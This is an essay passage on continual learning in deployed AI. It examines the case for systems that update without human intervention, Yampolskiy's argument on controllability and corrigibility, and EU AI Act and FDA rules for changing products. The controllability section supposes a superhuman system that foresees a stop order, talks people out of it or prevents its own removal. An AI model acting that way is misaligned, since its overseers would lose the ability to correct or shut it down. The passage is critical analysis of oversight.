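Some researchers want the system itself to decide when to learn. *Deployed Reinforcement Learning Should Be Continual* (Behdin, Roice and Mesbahi, 2026) argues for this in settings it calls *measurable deployment*, where the system still receives a reliable reward signal after release but the world is too complicated for it ever to find the best possible behaviour.

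They give four reasons why a fixed system falls behind. Its own actions change its surroundings, as when a recommendation system changes what people like. Outside conditions change, such as the seasons or the wear on a robot's joints. The people in charge change their goals. And the system faces situations that its training didn't cover. Since no fixed behaviour is best, they conclude that the best system never stops learning. They contrast periodic retraining, in which performance declines until people step in, with a learner that decides when and how to update "without human intervention".

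Besides Cursor's Tab model, their main commercial example is the ride service Lyft, which in 2021 began matching drivers with passengers using reinforcement learning that updates during use. Each match moves a driver across the city, which changes which matches are possible next. Lyft reported millions of additional rides and over $30 million in additional revenue a year. Its researchers also wrote that "trusting an algorithm that can update itself is difficult", and before the full release they ran experiments that alternated between the old and new systems.

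Behdin and colleagues respond to the objection that a fixed, well-tested system is safer. They argue that a fixed system either gets worse as the world changes or needs people to step in, and that both carry risks. A learner might also adapt to new safety rules without anyone training a new model. They recommend constant monitoring and a fallback system that can take over if the learner behaves unexpectedly.

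They are right that freezing a system does not make it safe. But "best" in their argument means best according to the reward, and they limit their position to cases where people can trust the reward. That condition is hard to meet for a system like CodeBot. Even Composer's reward had a gap that Cursor's staff had to notice and close. The examples also don't fully support the conclusion. They are evidence for frequent learning, but not for learning without people, because Cursor's staff release each new version of Tab and Lyft's staff tested the learning system before they relied on it.

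When a system updates without a human deciding that it should, people lose one of the points at which they can control it. This may be acceptable for matching drivers with passengers, where the range of actions is narrow and the results are easy to count. It is much harder to justify for an agent that can run commands on a company's computers. A fallback system helps only if something outside the learning system decides when to switch to it.

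### Can anyone fully control an advanced system?

The computer scientist Roman Yampolskiy argues in *On Controllability of AI* (2020) that people cannot fully control an AI system much more capable than they are. He distinguishes four kinds of control, using the example of a passenger in a self-driving car. Under explicit control, the car stops as soon as the passenger tells it to, even in the middle of a motorway. Under implicit control, it stops at the first safe place instead. Under aligned control, it works out that the passenger who asked to stop probably needs a toilet, and drives to a rest stop. Under delegated control, it takes the passenger to a gym without waiting for an order, because it has concluded that exercise would do them good.

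The examples lead to a dilemma. A system that follows orders literally is dangerous because people cannot foresee everything their orders imply. Letting the system use its own judgement is safer in this respect, but the more it does so, the less the person decides. Yampolskiy adds a logical puzzle about the order "Disobey!", which a system violates whether it obeys or not. He also argues that to control a system, people would have to understand, predict and verify what it does, and that their ability to do each of these is limited and declines as the system becomes more capable.

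The puzzle proves little about practical control. It shows that no system can satisfy every order that can be put into words, but an engineer only needs CodeBot to obey a short list of instructions, such as "halt", "forget this note" and "restore last week's version". Similarly, the classic results on the limits of verification rule out only a method that would work for every possible program. Engineers can choose to build programs they can verify, though this helps little with neural networks, which nobody can verify in full today.

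The dilemma is more serious, but it treats two things a person might want to decide as one. The car can choose where to stop while the passenger keeps the power to overrule it. CodeBot can interpret a vague request and still accept a correction. Yampolskiy's best answer is that the power to overrule could become useless if the system is far more capable than the person. Such a system could foresee the order to stop, talk the person out of giving it, or make sure it comes too late. Nobody has shown that corrigibility will survive such a difference in ability, but this doesn't prove that control is impossible.

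His argument is therefore strong against any promise of complete control over a superhuman system, but weaker against limited control over the systems that companies sell now. Continual learning makes his concern more pressing in one way, because a system could become harder to understand and predict while in use, without a new release at which people would reconsider it. Kieseberg and colleagues advise preparing for failures instead of relying on trust. This advice fits his pessimism, but it works only if people can see the failure and the system does not prevent its own removal.

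### Law for products that change

Law has usually dealt with finished products, which an authority can assess once. The EU's AI Act, as adopted in 2024, adapts this approach to systems that keep learning after sale. Its strictest duties are for "high-risk" systems, which include those that assess whether a person should get credit. These duties would cover the bank's loan assistant but probably not CodeBot in ordinary use. They had not yet started to apply in October 2026.

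Under Article 43 of the Act, a high-risk system needs a new assessment after a *substantial modification*. Changes that a system makes by learning do not count if the provider decided on them in advance and described them in the technical documents at the first assessment. Article 15 requires developers to remove or reduce the risk that biased outputs become inputs to later learning. Under Article 25, a company that substantially modifies someone else's high-risk system takes on the provider's duties. If a bank's staff taught the loan assistant a policy that its maker had not planned for, the bank could become responsible for the whole system.

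The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) has a similar arrangement for medical devices. A maker can submit a *predetermined change control plan* with the device. Once the FDA has authorised the plan, the maker can make the planned changes without a new application. According to the agency's guidance, a plan describes the intended changes, sets out how the maker will develop, test and release them, and assesses their benefits and risks. For example, a maker of software that reads eye scans might plan to retrain it for new camera models and set a minimum accuracy for each new version. The plan should also state whether changes will happen automatically and whether they will be the same in every hospital.

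Under both schemes, a system may legally learn only within limits approved in advance. This suits an eye scanner, which has one purpose and a measurable error rate. It works much less well for a general-purpose assistant, because its makers cannot list what thousands of users will teach it. The assistant's limits would have to be either so wide that approval was nearly meaningless or so narrow that they ruled out most learning.

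Other rules, including parts of the EU AI Act and California's SB 53, apply to models based on how much computing power was used to train them. Wilf-Townsend points out that training compute becomes a worse guide to a model's abilities if the model gains new ones in use. Rules about how a company develops its models would also be less effective, because important changes would happen after the company had finished developing the model.

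His example of liability involves three parties. A developer takes effective steps to keep its model from discriminating by race. A software company retrains the model for the insurance industry. An insurance agent then uses it every day and unintentionally teaches it to discriminate against clients. The agent caused the change but may have been unable to notice it. The software company knew the industry and its risks. The developer understands the model best but did not cause the problem and may not be able to see the retrained copy.

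The companies that build the leading models now understand them best and determine most of what they do, so they are the obvious parties to regulate. Learning in use would give some of that control to people with much less expertise. Wilf-Townsend sees a good case for holding users responsible if they deliberately train a model to break the law, but some of them would be hard to find or unable to pay. Regulators could monitor each customer's copy, but that would considerably reduce customers' privacy. They could also regulate which kinds of change developers allow in their models. That would be easier if developers keep the copies on their own servers than if each copy learns on its user's computer.
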